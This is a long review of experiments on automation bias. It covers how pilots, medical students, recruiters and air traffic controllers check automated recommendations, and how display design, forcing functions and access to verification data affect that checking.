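Every difference in the table is statistically significant. Students were slightly better at judging the information without a recommendation, which suggests they examined it more closely. Their workload ratings support this reading. Students with charts reported a higher workload than students without charts in the missions without recommendations, but not in the missions with them.

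Students with recommendations scrutinised the information less but still chose better, because the loss was small and the advice was useful. Over 60 missions, a drop of one percentage point is less than one extra misjudgement, while a rise of four points is more than two extra correct choices. These students also did better than either the aid or students working alone, so they must have used the advice to correct some of their own mistakes and overruled some of the aid's.

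Students could show that gain overall and still make more mistakes on the missions where the aid is wrong. Suppose a block contains 50 sound recommendations and 10 wrong ones. A student who is right 85 per cent of the time on every kind of mission would make 51 correct choices without recommendations, including eight or nine on the missions where the aid errs. With recommendations, the same student might make 47 correct choices when the advice is sound but only six when it is wrong, for a total of 53. To detect this, researchers would have to compare results with and without advice on the missions where the aid errs.

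Gegoff and colleagues found that in the missions with recommendations, students with charts chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, significantly more often than students without charts. The charts made no significant difference in the missions without recommendations, where the researchers had expected them to help most because students would have more reason to study them.

The effect of the charts did not differ significantly between missions with a recommendation and missions without one (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that charts need a recommendation to be useful, and no support for withholding the recommendation.

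The charts may have done so little by themselves partly because the students could already work out the answer from the map. The charts also repeated the aid's mistakes, whether or not the screen named a vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that such charts are themselves a low degree of automation. A fresh weather report, by contrast, can contradict the aid. Removing the recommendation may help more if the remaining evidence is independent of the aid, as a weather report is.

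### Pilots and the computer's route

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies with a focus on healthcare, is more favourable to leaving out the recommendation. It lists giving information instead of a recommendation among the factors that may reduce the bias. But without a recommendation, operators also lose any benefit they got from good advice, as an early experiment with airline pilots illustrates.

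In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 pilots reroute flights around storms. Every pilot could sketch routes on a weather map, and the computer worked out each route's fuel use and arrival time. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both options, and the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case.

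In the first case, nine pilots in each of the groups with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, which was reasonable. Only two of the ten pilots who had to sketch a route chose it, and six stayed farther from the storm. Sketching made them choose one leg at a time, and at one junction the more direct leg passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The pilots given a complete route had the same forecast but did not have to make that choice, and most looked at the route on the national map without raising the question.

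The computer treated forecasts as certain, so in the third case, with its strictest limits, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. One of the pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, compared with three of those who could ask the computer for a route and four of those who received its proposal automatically.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio comes from four pilots in one group of ten and one pilot in another group of ten. If the design had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 30 per cent of the time.

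Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who could only sketch routes and three of those who could ask for one. Several produced a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and returned to the computer's route. They did not seem to consider how uncertain the weather around that route was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

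Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation. These pilots explored more alternatives than any other group, but they treated the computer's route as the default and kept it unless another was clearly better. A researcher who measured checking by the number of alternatives explored would have rated them the most careful.

Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch turned south into headwinds, and three pilots in that group had not opened the wind display. The southern routes used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route, which all ten pilots with an automatic proposal chose. In the third case, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western one. Another arrived at the poor eastern route without help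 from the computer.

Layton and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the computer offers the best route on each side of the storm and the pilot has to choose between them. This would save pilots much of the searching but still give them a reason to compare routes. However, the researchers warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor.

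### Judging first, waiting or asking

A designer who wants to keep the recommendation can change when it appears. The aid might show its advice only after operators enter their own judgement, after a delay, or on request. These are *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine for measures that interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision and prompt people to think.

Operators who judge before seeing the aid's recommendation gain useful information, because they can see whether they disagree with it. Suppose a crew choosing between two airports would be right 85 per cent of the time alone, the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 18.5 per cent of diversions. The aid will be wrong in 23 per cent of those cases, compared with less than 1 per cent of the cases where they agree.

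With the losses from the Northfield example, a check is worth about 17.6 units after a disagreement and has a slightly negative value after an agreement. The crew should therefore check when they disagree with the aid. They should not simply insist on their own choice, because the aid is still right in 77 per cent of those cases. Agreement is much less reassuring if the crew and the aid both rely on the same old forecast, because their errors are then no longer independent. It is also less reassuring if the crew saw the recommendation before making up their minds.

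Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three kinds of forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its choice of replacement. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of meals.

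Some participants saw the AI's advice at once, and one version of this design also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button to see the advice. Each participant worked with two designs, and some had no AI for one set of questions.

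| Correct ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 64 to 48 per cent. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, they did far worse than people without an AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, people accepted 26 per cent of wrong suggestions with forcing and 30 per cent without it, but this difference was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly either, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people judge first over making them wait or ask for the suggestion.

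The bottom row is estimated from the other two, given that the AI was right three-quarters of the time. It suggests that forcing also led people to make less use of good advice. Over 100 questions, they would gain about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. These nearly cancel out if both kinds of mistake matter equally.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings differ less than this implies. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, though participants found the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence is that participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

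Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, forcing significantly improved the full decision only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, from 2 to 11 per cent correct. But the gains in picking the ingredient to remove were similar for those who enjoy such thinking (21 percentage points) and those who do not (17 points).

In Johnson's 2025 experiment with the invented bone disease, participants judged each case alone before seeing the AI's answer, yet some still gave up correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them. Johnson compared levels of risk, not orders of presentation, so it is possible that more participants would have deferred if they had seen the AI's answer first. Still, an initial judgement protects operators only if they are prepared to defend it or investigate the disagreement.

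Advice on request works best if people know when they need it. In *Is it auto or manual?*, participants judged moving dots and could request advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. Without it, they were right on about 95 per cent of easy displays and 55 per cent of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, someone who followed the advice only on hard displays would be right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for someone who never used it and 70 per cent for someone who always did. Operators who cannot tell easy cases from hard ones would lose much of that benefit, as may happen when a misleading forecast makes a hard diversion look easy.

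All these designs take time. Students in the vehicle task took about 16 seconds to make a correct decision with a recommendation, so a 30-second delay could almost triple that unless they worked on the problem while they waited. Asking operators for their judgement first means they must make a complete decision unaided, which takes up much of the time the aid was supposed to save. This is practical for a crew considering a diversion with an hour's spare fuel, but not for a pilot who has seconds to avoid another aircraft.

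## How hard the verification information is to reach

Designs that make operators judge before seeing the recommendation, or wait for it, add time to every decision, including those that need no check. A designer can instead show the recommendation at once and make it easier to check. Knowing which part of a check takes the effort helps the designer do this.

On the Northfield flight deck with a "weather" button, a check has four parts. The crew must first *find* the right data, by deciding that the weather is worth looking up, rather than the fuel or the runway length, and knowing which page shows it. They then *open* the page and *interpret* the report, picking out the visibility figure and working out whether it allows a landing. Finally, they *combine* that figure with the advice, since fog that will clear before they arrive may not rule Northfield out.

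Opening the page is the easiest part of the check to measure, but it may be the smallest. If the whole check takes 2 units of effort and opening the page takes 0.2, removing the button press saves only a tenth of the effort. Printing "below landing minimum" beside the visibility figure could save more, because the crew would no longer have to look up the minimum and compare the two.

### Verification complexity

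*Verification complexity* is how hard it is to tell whether an aid is working correctly. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, used the idea to explain why people follow faulty aids in some tasks but not in others. They searched research from 1983 to 2015, found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them on health care. They included only studies in which people could both check the aid and do the task by hand.

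Human factors researchers mostly believed that automation bias occurred only when people were multitasking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had linked complacency to multitasking too. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias also occurred when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the aid was complex.

The two views may be compatible, because a difficult check and competing tasks can each make the total demand on an operator too high. A pilot who is flying and talking on the radio may have too little attention left for an easy check, such as glancing at a gauge. A doctor with only one patient to think about may still be overloaded if the check involves comparing a test result, a medical history and several drugs.

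To compare such different tasks, Lyell and Coiera grouped them and rated each for verification complexity. These ratings involved judgement because researchers had no agreed way to measure complexity. Some had judged a task by its mental demands, and others by how many people got it right.

The review's conclusion is also limited because few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it. Suppose people working alone miss 10 per cent of problems in a simple task and 40 per cent in a complex one, and a faulty aid raises each figure by 15 percentage points, to 25 and 55 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the figures with the aid might conclude that complexity had increased automation bias, although the aid raised the miss rate equally in both tasks.

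### Looking up medicines

An experiment on electronic prescribing included the missing comparison. Electronic prescribing systems let doctors order medicines on a computer and alert them if an order looks dangerous. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported the errors people made with a simulated system. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) then analysed what the same people had looked up.

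The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each scenario gave them a short patient history and a list of medicines, one of which was unsafe for that patient. They had to prescribe every medicine except any they believed to be unsafe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

In some scenarios the students had no alerts. In others, a correct aid alerted them to the unsafe medicine. In the rest, an incorrect aid gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one.

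Students could check any medicine in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference included in the system, by opening its entry from the alert, the patient's medication chart or the order-entry screen. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had made sure that the entries contained clear and sufficient information to identify each error. The experimenters told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

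The software logged which entries students opened and how long they viewed them. The 2019 analysis covers six scenarios per student, two for each version of the aid.

| | No aid | Correct aid | Incorrect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the unsafe medicine's entry | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |
| Prescribed it after opening its entry | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
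| Prescribed it without opening its entry | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Share of task time spent viewing entries | 34% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

The last row gives estimates from a statistical model and covers only scenarios in which students opened at least one entry.

Students opened the unsafe medicine's handbook entry about three times as often without an aid as with one that had missed the danger. But when the incorrect aid gave a false alert, they opened the entry for the medicine it named 48.9 per cent of the time. The alerts seem to have directed students' checking more than they reduced it. An alert saves the doctor from having to work out which medicine to look up.

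The false alert may also have led students to stop searching early. Every scenario contained one unsafe medicine, so students who had dealt with an alert may have assumed they had found it. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two kinds of error, because whenever the aid was wrong, it made both possible.

Checking went with fewer commission errors as well. After a false alert, students who had not opened the entry left out the safe medicine 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.9 per cent for those who had. (By coincidence, these percentages are the same as those for omission errors with the incorrect aid, although the numbers of cases differ.)

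Viewing time had a weaker relationship with errors. Students who missed the unsafe medicine spent an average of 24.7 per cent of their time viewing entries, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who caught it. For false alerts, students who made a commission error averaged 23.6 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent for those who did not. Students took a median of two and three-quarter minutes over the shorter scenarios, so these gaps amount to roughly six and ten seconds.

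Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The comparison between students who opened an entry and those who did not is weak evidence for this, because the students chose what to open. A student who half remembered that a drug was dangerous for people with kidney disease would be more likely both to open its entry and to recognise the danger. The evidence that the incorrect aid led students to look up the unsafe medicine less often is stronger, because every student worked both with and without the aid.

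### What easier access could have prevented

Students missed 30 percentage points more of the unsafe medicines with the incorrect aid than with no aid. By a rough estimate from the table, unopened entries account for about 12 of those points. If students with the incorrect aid had opened the right entry 47.1 per cent of the time, as they did without an aid, and their error rates with and without opening it had stayed the same, they would have missed about 65 per cent of the unsafe medicines instead of 77. Using the error rates from students without an aid instead gives about 7 points.

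Much of the remaining increase came from students who did not open the entry in either condition. Without an aid, they avoided 42.5 per cent of the unsafe medicines, presumably because they knew enough to recognise the danger, but with the incorrect aid they avoided only 17.2 per cent. The lack of an alert may therefore have discouraged students from thinking about a medicine as well as from looking it up, and a quicker route to the handbook would help only with looking it up. The estimate is rough because the students who opened entries with one version of the aid may differ from those who opened them with another.

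Many students also failed to use the information once they had opened it. With no aid, those who opened the right entry still missed the danger 35.4 per cent of the time, so automation cannot have caused these errors. The students had to read the entry, pick out the relevant warning and match it to something in the patient's history. Making the entry reachable in fewer clicks does not make it easier to interpret the information or combine it with the history. With the incorrect aid, the figure was 45.9 per cent, but it comes from only 37 cases and the difference could easily be due to chance.

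Lyell and colleagues recommend giving clinicians only the relevant information, when, where and in the form they need it. A prescribing system might show only the sentence of a handbook entry that applies to the patient. Clinicians would have less to interpret, but the system would have to choose the sentence. If the software that failed to raise an alert also chose the extract, it could omit the crucial warning for the same reason, such as its data not connecting the drug with kidney disease. Clinicians would therefore still need a link to the full entry.

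### Longer lists did not produce more errors

The prescribing experiment also tested whether automation bias gets worse when checking is more complex. The shorter scenarios listed three medicines and three facts that might make one of them unsafe, such as an allergy or a test result. The longer ones listed eight medicines and nine such facts. A student who compared every medicine with every other medicine and every fact would make 12 comparisons in a short scenario and 100 in a long one.

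Students' checking time increased far less than the number of medicines. They spent 33.6 per cent of their time viewing entries in the scenarios with three medicines and 19.5 per cent in those with eight, which took about twice as long. Based on the median times, that is roughly 55 seconds of viewing for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine.

Even so, errors did not increase. With the incorrect aid, students missed 79.2 per cent of the unsafe medicines in the shorter scenarios and 75 per cent in the longer ones. This does not fit Lyell and Coiera's theory that complex checks produce more automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the shorter scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full effect. Testing this would require a much easier scenario, perhaps with one medicine and one allergy. It is also possible that few students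 attempted a complete check in either kind of scenario, in which case most would not have done the extra checking that the longer list required.

A separate analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed unsafe medicines had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. This fits the idea that checking takes mental effort, which students who skipped it avoided. It fits less well with Lyell and Coiera's review, which had suggested reducing mental load to reduce automation bias, on the view that people rely on an aid when a task overloads them. On that view, students who made errors should have had the higher load. However, mental load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who avoided them.

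The experiment does support the review's claim that automation bias can occur without multitasking. The students had no second task and no time limit. In other scenarios, the software interrupted them while they were viewing drug information and made them calculate a dose before continuing. The interruptions had no significant effect on either kind of error.

### Separating the aid from the cost of access

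The handbook was equally easy to reach with and without the aid, except that each alert linked to the relevant entry. The experiment therefore shows how an aid changes what people check, but not how much they would have checked if the handbook had been harder to reach. Lyell and colleagues list the accessibility of verification information among the factors that still need study.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by testing people with and without an aid, and with the handbook either one click or four clicks away. If the extra clicks reduced look-ups from 50 to 40 per cent without an aid and from 30 to 20 per cent with one, they would deter both groups equally. If look-ups with an aid instead fell from 30 to 5 per cent, the extra clicks would deter people much more when they had a ready answer. Easy access to the handbook would then be most valuable in systems with an aid.

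In the first Berlin spacecraft experiment, the faults that took more steps to verify were also harder to diagnose, so the number of steps may not have been the only reason that students skipped more checks on them. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the effort a check takes, but they varied how hard the information was to interpret rather than how hard it was to find or open.

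### Alarms that operators can check

Alarms offer a simpler setting for studying how the effort of reaching information affects checking. An operator can act on an alarm at once, ignore it, or first look at the raw data, which researchers call *alarm validity information*. If the data always show whether the alarm is true, the best choice depends on how often alarms are true and on three costs.

For example, suppose that ignoring a real problem leads to a loss of 100 units and acting on a false alarm leads to a loss of 20. If alarms are true with probability *q*, the average loss is 20(1 − *q*) from acting at once and 100*q* from ignoring the alarm. The only loss from checking first is the effort of reaching the data. The table shows how often alarms have to be true for each response to have the smallest average loss.

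| Cost of looking | Ignore the alarm | Look at the data first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 5% | 5% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 10 | Below 10% | 10% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 15 | Below 15% | 15% to 25% | Above 25% |
| 20 | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |

As the data become harder to reach, a sensible operator checks them over a narrower range of alarm reliability. The range shrinks from both ends. If 60 per cent of alarms are true, an operator should check the data first when checking costs 5 units but act at once when it costs 10. If 8 per cent are true, the same increase in cost means the operator should ignore the alarm instead of checking. Poor access can therefore lead operators in one control room to obey alarms without checking and operators in another to ignore them.

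In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) combined earlier experiments to find how people's responses change with the reliability of an alarm system. Schuler considered silence as well as alarms, since an operator can also take silence to mean that all is well or check the data anyway.

| Response | Slope |
|---|---|
| Acting on an alarm without checking | 0.74 |
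| Checking an alarm | −0.52 |
| Accepting silence without checking | 0.89 |
| Checking during silence | −0.90 |

If the slopes relate percentages to percentages, a 10-point rise in the share of alarms that are true goes with about 7 points more action without checking and 5 points less checking. A 10-point rise in the share of silences that are correct goes with 9 points less checking.

Checking therefore depended more on how reliable the system was when it gave no alarm than on how reliable its alarms were, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, operators will be especially unlikely to notice a missed problem when the system seldom misses one. The prescribing students likewise looked up about half of the medicines that triggered a false alert but few of the unsafe ones that triggered no alert.

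These changes are gradual, whereas the best strategy in the example switches abruptly from one response to another. People may still have chosen well. If one person starts acting on alarms without checking first when 60 per cent are true, and another when 80 per cent are, the group average will rise gradually even though each person switches abruptly. The penalties for errors and checks may also have been different in the earlier experiments than in the example.

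Schuler worked out a theoretical best strategy for operators who can consult fully informative data, and compared people's behaviour with it. Five groups of 25 people did a tracking task while looking for threats in images with an imperfect aid, whose reliability differed between groups. Participants used the feedback from each trial to adjust their responses to alarms and to silence separately, and their behaviour moved towards the theoretical best. Schuler says the strategy needs more empirical testing.

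In a reanalysis of other data and a further experiment, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to tracking. Their score depended on both tasks, and checking images took time away from tracking, so they changed their behaviour to improve their overall performance. People who knew in advance how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster than those who did not.

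Participants in these experiments could learn from the results of each trial, which many operators cannot do. A doctor who withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert may never find out that it was safe. In the prescribing experiment, the experimenters described the aid as highly accurate, but it was wrong in half of the scenarios in which students had it. Students who seldom opened the handbook had little chance of discovering how often it was wrong.

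## Surface and layered displays

Layering can hide both the data and the sign that there is something to check. Operators weigh the effort of reaching data only once they have thought of looking. On the flight deck where Northfield's weather report is behind a button, the crew can open it with one press, but they first have to think of doing so. If the report had been on the main screen, they might have noticed the visibility figure falling while they were looking at something else, and that could have been their only reason to question the recommendation.

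*Augmented Visual Feedback*, a paper on visual aids for work such as air traffic control, cites the well-established problem that people cannot find what they need when a display contains everything that might be useful. Designers therefore use layers, and have to choose which information to put behind a menu.

### Looking through a keyhole

David Woods, who studies how people control complex systems, compares a computer screen to a keyhole because it shows only a small part of a large body of data. If a plant's computer holds 300 pages and its control room has six screens, the operators see 2 per cent of the pages at a time. They have to remember what the other pages contain, decide which to open next and piece together what they have seen. Every gauge on an old control panel had a permanent place, so an operator crossing the room could notice an odd reading by chance, whereas operators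 using screens mostly see what they have already decided to look for.

Early pilots judged their position and height largely by looking out of the window. Pilots in an electronic cockpit depend mainly on displays, and much of their checking is comparing displays to see whether the autopilot's mode, the programmed route and the aircraft's speed are consistent. Mosier and colleagues, drawing on Woods, describe many of these displays as hidden stores of complex data, with functions that affect each other in ways a pilot may not anticipate. A pilot who has to remember a figure from one page while opening another can miss a mismatch that would be obvious if the pages were side by side.

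An uncluttered display can also mislead pilots about how much thought their job needs. Mosier and colleagues warn that graphics that reveal some faults at a glance may lead pilots to expect, wrongly, that they can manage the whole cockpit by glancing at it.

Some facts appear neither on the surface display nor in the layers beneath it. When US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the aircraft's systems were limiting how far the captain could raise its nose. According to Mosier and colleagues, no display alerted him to this, so he believed he had more control than he did.

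### Predicting where people look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of how people divide their looks between the parts of a display. They called it SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In a simple form,

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the tendency to look at area A. S is the area's salience, or how strongly it catches the eye, and EF is the effort of looking there. EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there, and V is the value of that information to the task. The lowercase letters are weights. Some versions multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them.

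In an invented example, a flight deck has a map, a recommendation panel, and a gauge that shows the current visibility at Northfield. Every weight is 1, and the map and the panel each score 10. The gauge's share of the crew's looks is its score divided by the total for all three areas.

| Where the gauge is | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Share of looks | Chance of at least one look in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
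| Main display | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23% | 93% |
| Another page | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9% | 61% |
| Another page, with an alert on the button | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 89% |
| Another page, and the crew no longer expect changes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5% | 39% |

The last column assumes that each look is independent of the one before, which is a simplification.

Moving the gauge to another page lowers its score by four points. Two are for the extra effort of opening the page and two are for lower salience, because a gauge on a closed page can't attract the crew's attention. An alert on the button recovers most of the loss, even though the page takes just as much effort to open. In the last row, the crew no longer expect the figure to change because they have rarely seen it change, which can easily happen when they rarely open the page.

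An ideal observer would ignore salience and effort and look wherever important new information was likely to appear. If the map scores 8 on expectancy and value together, the recommendation 7 and the gauge 5, this observer would give the gauge 25 per cent of looks. The gauge gets nearly that share on the main display, but only about a third of it on another page.

SEEV predicts only where people look, and some of the Berlin students looked at a reading without taking it in.

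### Moving the display to the centre

Expectancy may also explain why a better position improves monitoring so little. In the earlier experiments on complacency, the automated task was at the edge of the display, away from the tasks that people did by hand. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved it to the centre. The automation's reliability stayed constant for half of their participants and alternated between high and low for the other half. As in the earlier experiments, people monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied.

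In SEEV's terms, the central position reduced the effort of looking, but the automation performed steadily, so people had little reason to expect a failure. The experiment does not show that position is irrelevant, because the task was already visible at the edge of the screen. Moving it to the center was a much smaller change than bringing a gauge out from behind a menu.

A prominent recommendation can also draw attention away from the evidence beside it. Mosier and colleagues point out that salient automation can overwhelm other information that pilots need. In the example, if a designer made the recommendation flash, raising its score from 10 to 16, the gauge's share of looks would fall from 23 to 19 per cent even though the gauge stayed in the same place.

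### A dashboard with three levels

Some recruiters now choose whom to interview using a dashboard that ranks applicants. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether people check such a ranking less when its top level condenses more of the data.

The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. The first level of the dashboard listed all ten with an assessment of each. Clicking on an applicant opened a second level, with details of education, work experience and personality, and further pages on each. A third level contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

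The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only on the second level.

On the first level, about half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, as a percentage. The others saw ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality. The software recorded how long each person spent on each level, how often they clicked, and how many pages they visited.

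| Average per participant | Single score | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first level, first task | 106 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Time on first level, second task | 63 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.26 | 4.43 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in time are significant, and these do not include time spent on the deeper levels. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much they clicked or how many pages they opened. People with the single score apparently moved on to the details sooner and then examined them about as thoroughly as the other group did.

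Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend presenting data in less aggregated form to reduce automation bias. The case for this is weak. Three ratings take longer to read than one score, as the researchers acknowledge, so the extra time may not reflect more checking. Both versions also kept the evidence of error on the second level. The experiment therefore varied how much the first level summarised, but did not test showing the missing qualification there.

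The study does show that people will open a layer when the task plainly calls for it. On average, participants visited about eight second-level overview pages in each task. Those who visited more second-level pages also tended to choose more suitable applicants (correlations of 0.34 to 0.49), but this may be because careful people both read more and choose better.

Conditions were favourable, however, because participants had nothing else to do and the first level offered too little to judge an applicant properly. Scores above four out of five also left little room for one dashboard to score higher than the other. The researchers excluded four people who had finished both tasks unusually fast, citing data quality, but people who accept a ranking without checking it would also be fast.

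A warning about system errors changed checking more than the dashboard's design did. In the first task, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15.2 of the more detailed second-level pages, compared with 8.3 for those given only basic instructions. The warned group did not choose significantly more suitable applicants. They also spent less time on the overview pages on average (121 seconds against 234), so the number of pages opened and the time spent on pages can suggest different amounts of checking.

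### When the surface is too full

Clutter limits how much a designer can bring to the surface. Mosier and colleagues cite experiments by Kaber and colleagues (2008) suggesting that pilots may perform worse once clutter passes a threshold. This implies that a designer can add some items with little effect on performance, but that one more item may worsen it when the display is already near the threshold. The threshold is unlikely to be the same number of items on every display, since clutter also depends on how items are arranged and how much they resemble each other.

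Clutter can do harm by drawing looks away from other items, as the SEEV example shows. If the designer adds ten minor items to the main display, each with a score of 3, the visibility gauge's share of looks falls from 23 to 11 per cent, although its own score is unchanged. With about 13 such items, the crew would look at the gauge no more often than if it were on another page of the original display.

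The sensible response is to move the minor items into a layer and leave the gauge where it is. Mosier and colleagues similarly conclude from research on clutter that designers should both remove unnecessary items and make the critical ones more salient. A designer who judges a display only by its tidiness could remove the gauge while leaving decorative items in place.

Sound and touch can also warn operators without taking up space on the screen. Mosier and colleagues cite an experiment by Begault and Pittman (1996) in which pilots detected nearby traffic faster when an alert came from its direction than with a conventional display. Sklar and Sarter (1999) found that touch cues were better than visual ones for detecting unexpected changes in an autopilot's mode. These methods work well for signalling events, such as a mode change or an approaching aircraft, but are much less suitable for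 presenting the figures a crew needs to compare afterwards.

A head-up display saves space by projecting altitude, speed and flight path onto the pilot's view through the windscreen. Pilots can then monitor the instruments and the outside world together. But the projection takes up part of the view, and the experiments on clutter include similar displays, so designers still have to choose what to show.

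### Drawing the limits of the process

A surface display could be more useful if it showed the limits on the process the operator controls instead of a selection of readings. Designers who use *ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992, first identify these limits and then draw them on the display. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* divides them into physical and intentional constraints. The amount of fuel on board is a physical constraint on a diversion, and an airline's rule about the lowest visibility for a landing is an intentional one.

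Designers find these constraints with an *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the system at several levels, from its purposes down to its parts. They can trace the links up from a part to see why it matters, or down from a purpose to see how the system achieves it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System*, this analysis determines what information belongs on the display. A second analysis examines whether people handle each task by practised skill, by rules or by reasoning from knowledge, and determines what form the information should take.

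If 12 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 10 flow out, for example, the tank should gain 2 litres a second. A conventional display gives the two flows and the water level as separate numbers, perhaps on separate pages. An ecological display combines them in one figure whose sloping side shows which way the level should be moving. If the tank is actually losing 1 litre a second, the level falls while the slope shows it should rise, and 3 litres a second are unaccounted for. The operator can see without doing the subtraction that the tank has a leak or a faulty sensor, even if an aid reports that all is well.

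The same balance reveals a leak whatever caused it, so such a display can help with faults that no designer foresaw. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) proposes the approach for nuclear control rooms for this reason. Some evidence also comes from driving. The paper on driving warnings cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people with an ecological display judged situations more accurately and confidently than people with a conventional one, and understood them faster when they had only a brief view.

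For the Northfield diversion, an ecological display might outline on the map the area the aircraft can reach with its fuel, and shade every airport where visibility is too low for landing. The display would shade Northfield even though the aid ranked it first, unless both used the same outdated forecast.

### Checking advice about aircraft conflicts

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a display of this type helps people diagnose faulty advice. Sixteen participants supervised simulated air traffic while automation detected conflicts between aircraft and advised how to resolve them. The automation relied on data that could be wrong, and participants could take over whenever they thought it necessary.

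The display was a *solution space diagram*, which shows the headings and speeds a chosen aircraft could fly and marks the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft. The unmarked combinations are possible solutions, so a controller can see whether the automation's advice is one of them and what the others are.

Controllers can also use the zones to check the data, because each zone depends on where another aircraft is and how it is moving. If the automation has the wrong position for an aircraft, that aircraft's zone will lie in a direction that does not match its symbol on the radar screen. To notice this, a controller has to know which zone belongs to which aircraft. Borst and colleagues tested explicit links that relate parts of the display in this way.

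Participants became significantly better at detecting and diagnosing faults in a complex traffic scenario. But the links also led them to take control from the automation whether or not there was a fault, according to *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, a summary of the experiment.

In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, a more transparent display made people more inclined to agree with the aid. The difference may arise because the vehicle display gave reasons for the recommended vehicle, while the solution space diagram shows every safe course, with the automation's choice as one of many. A controller who sees a safe course they prefer has a reason to take over even when the advice is sound.

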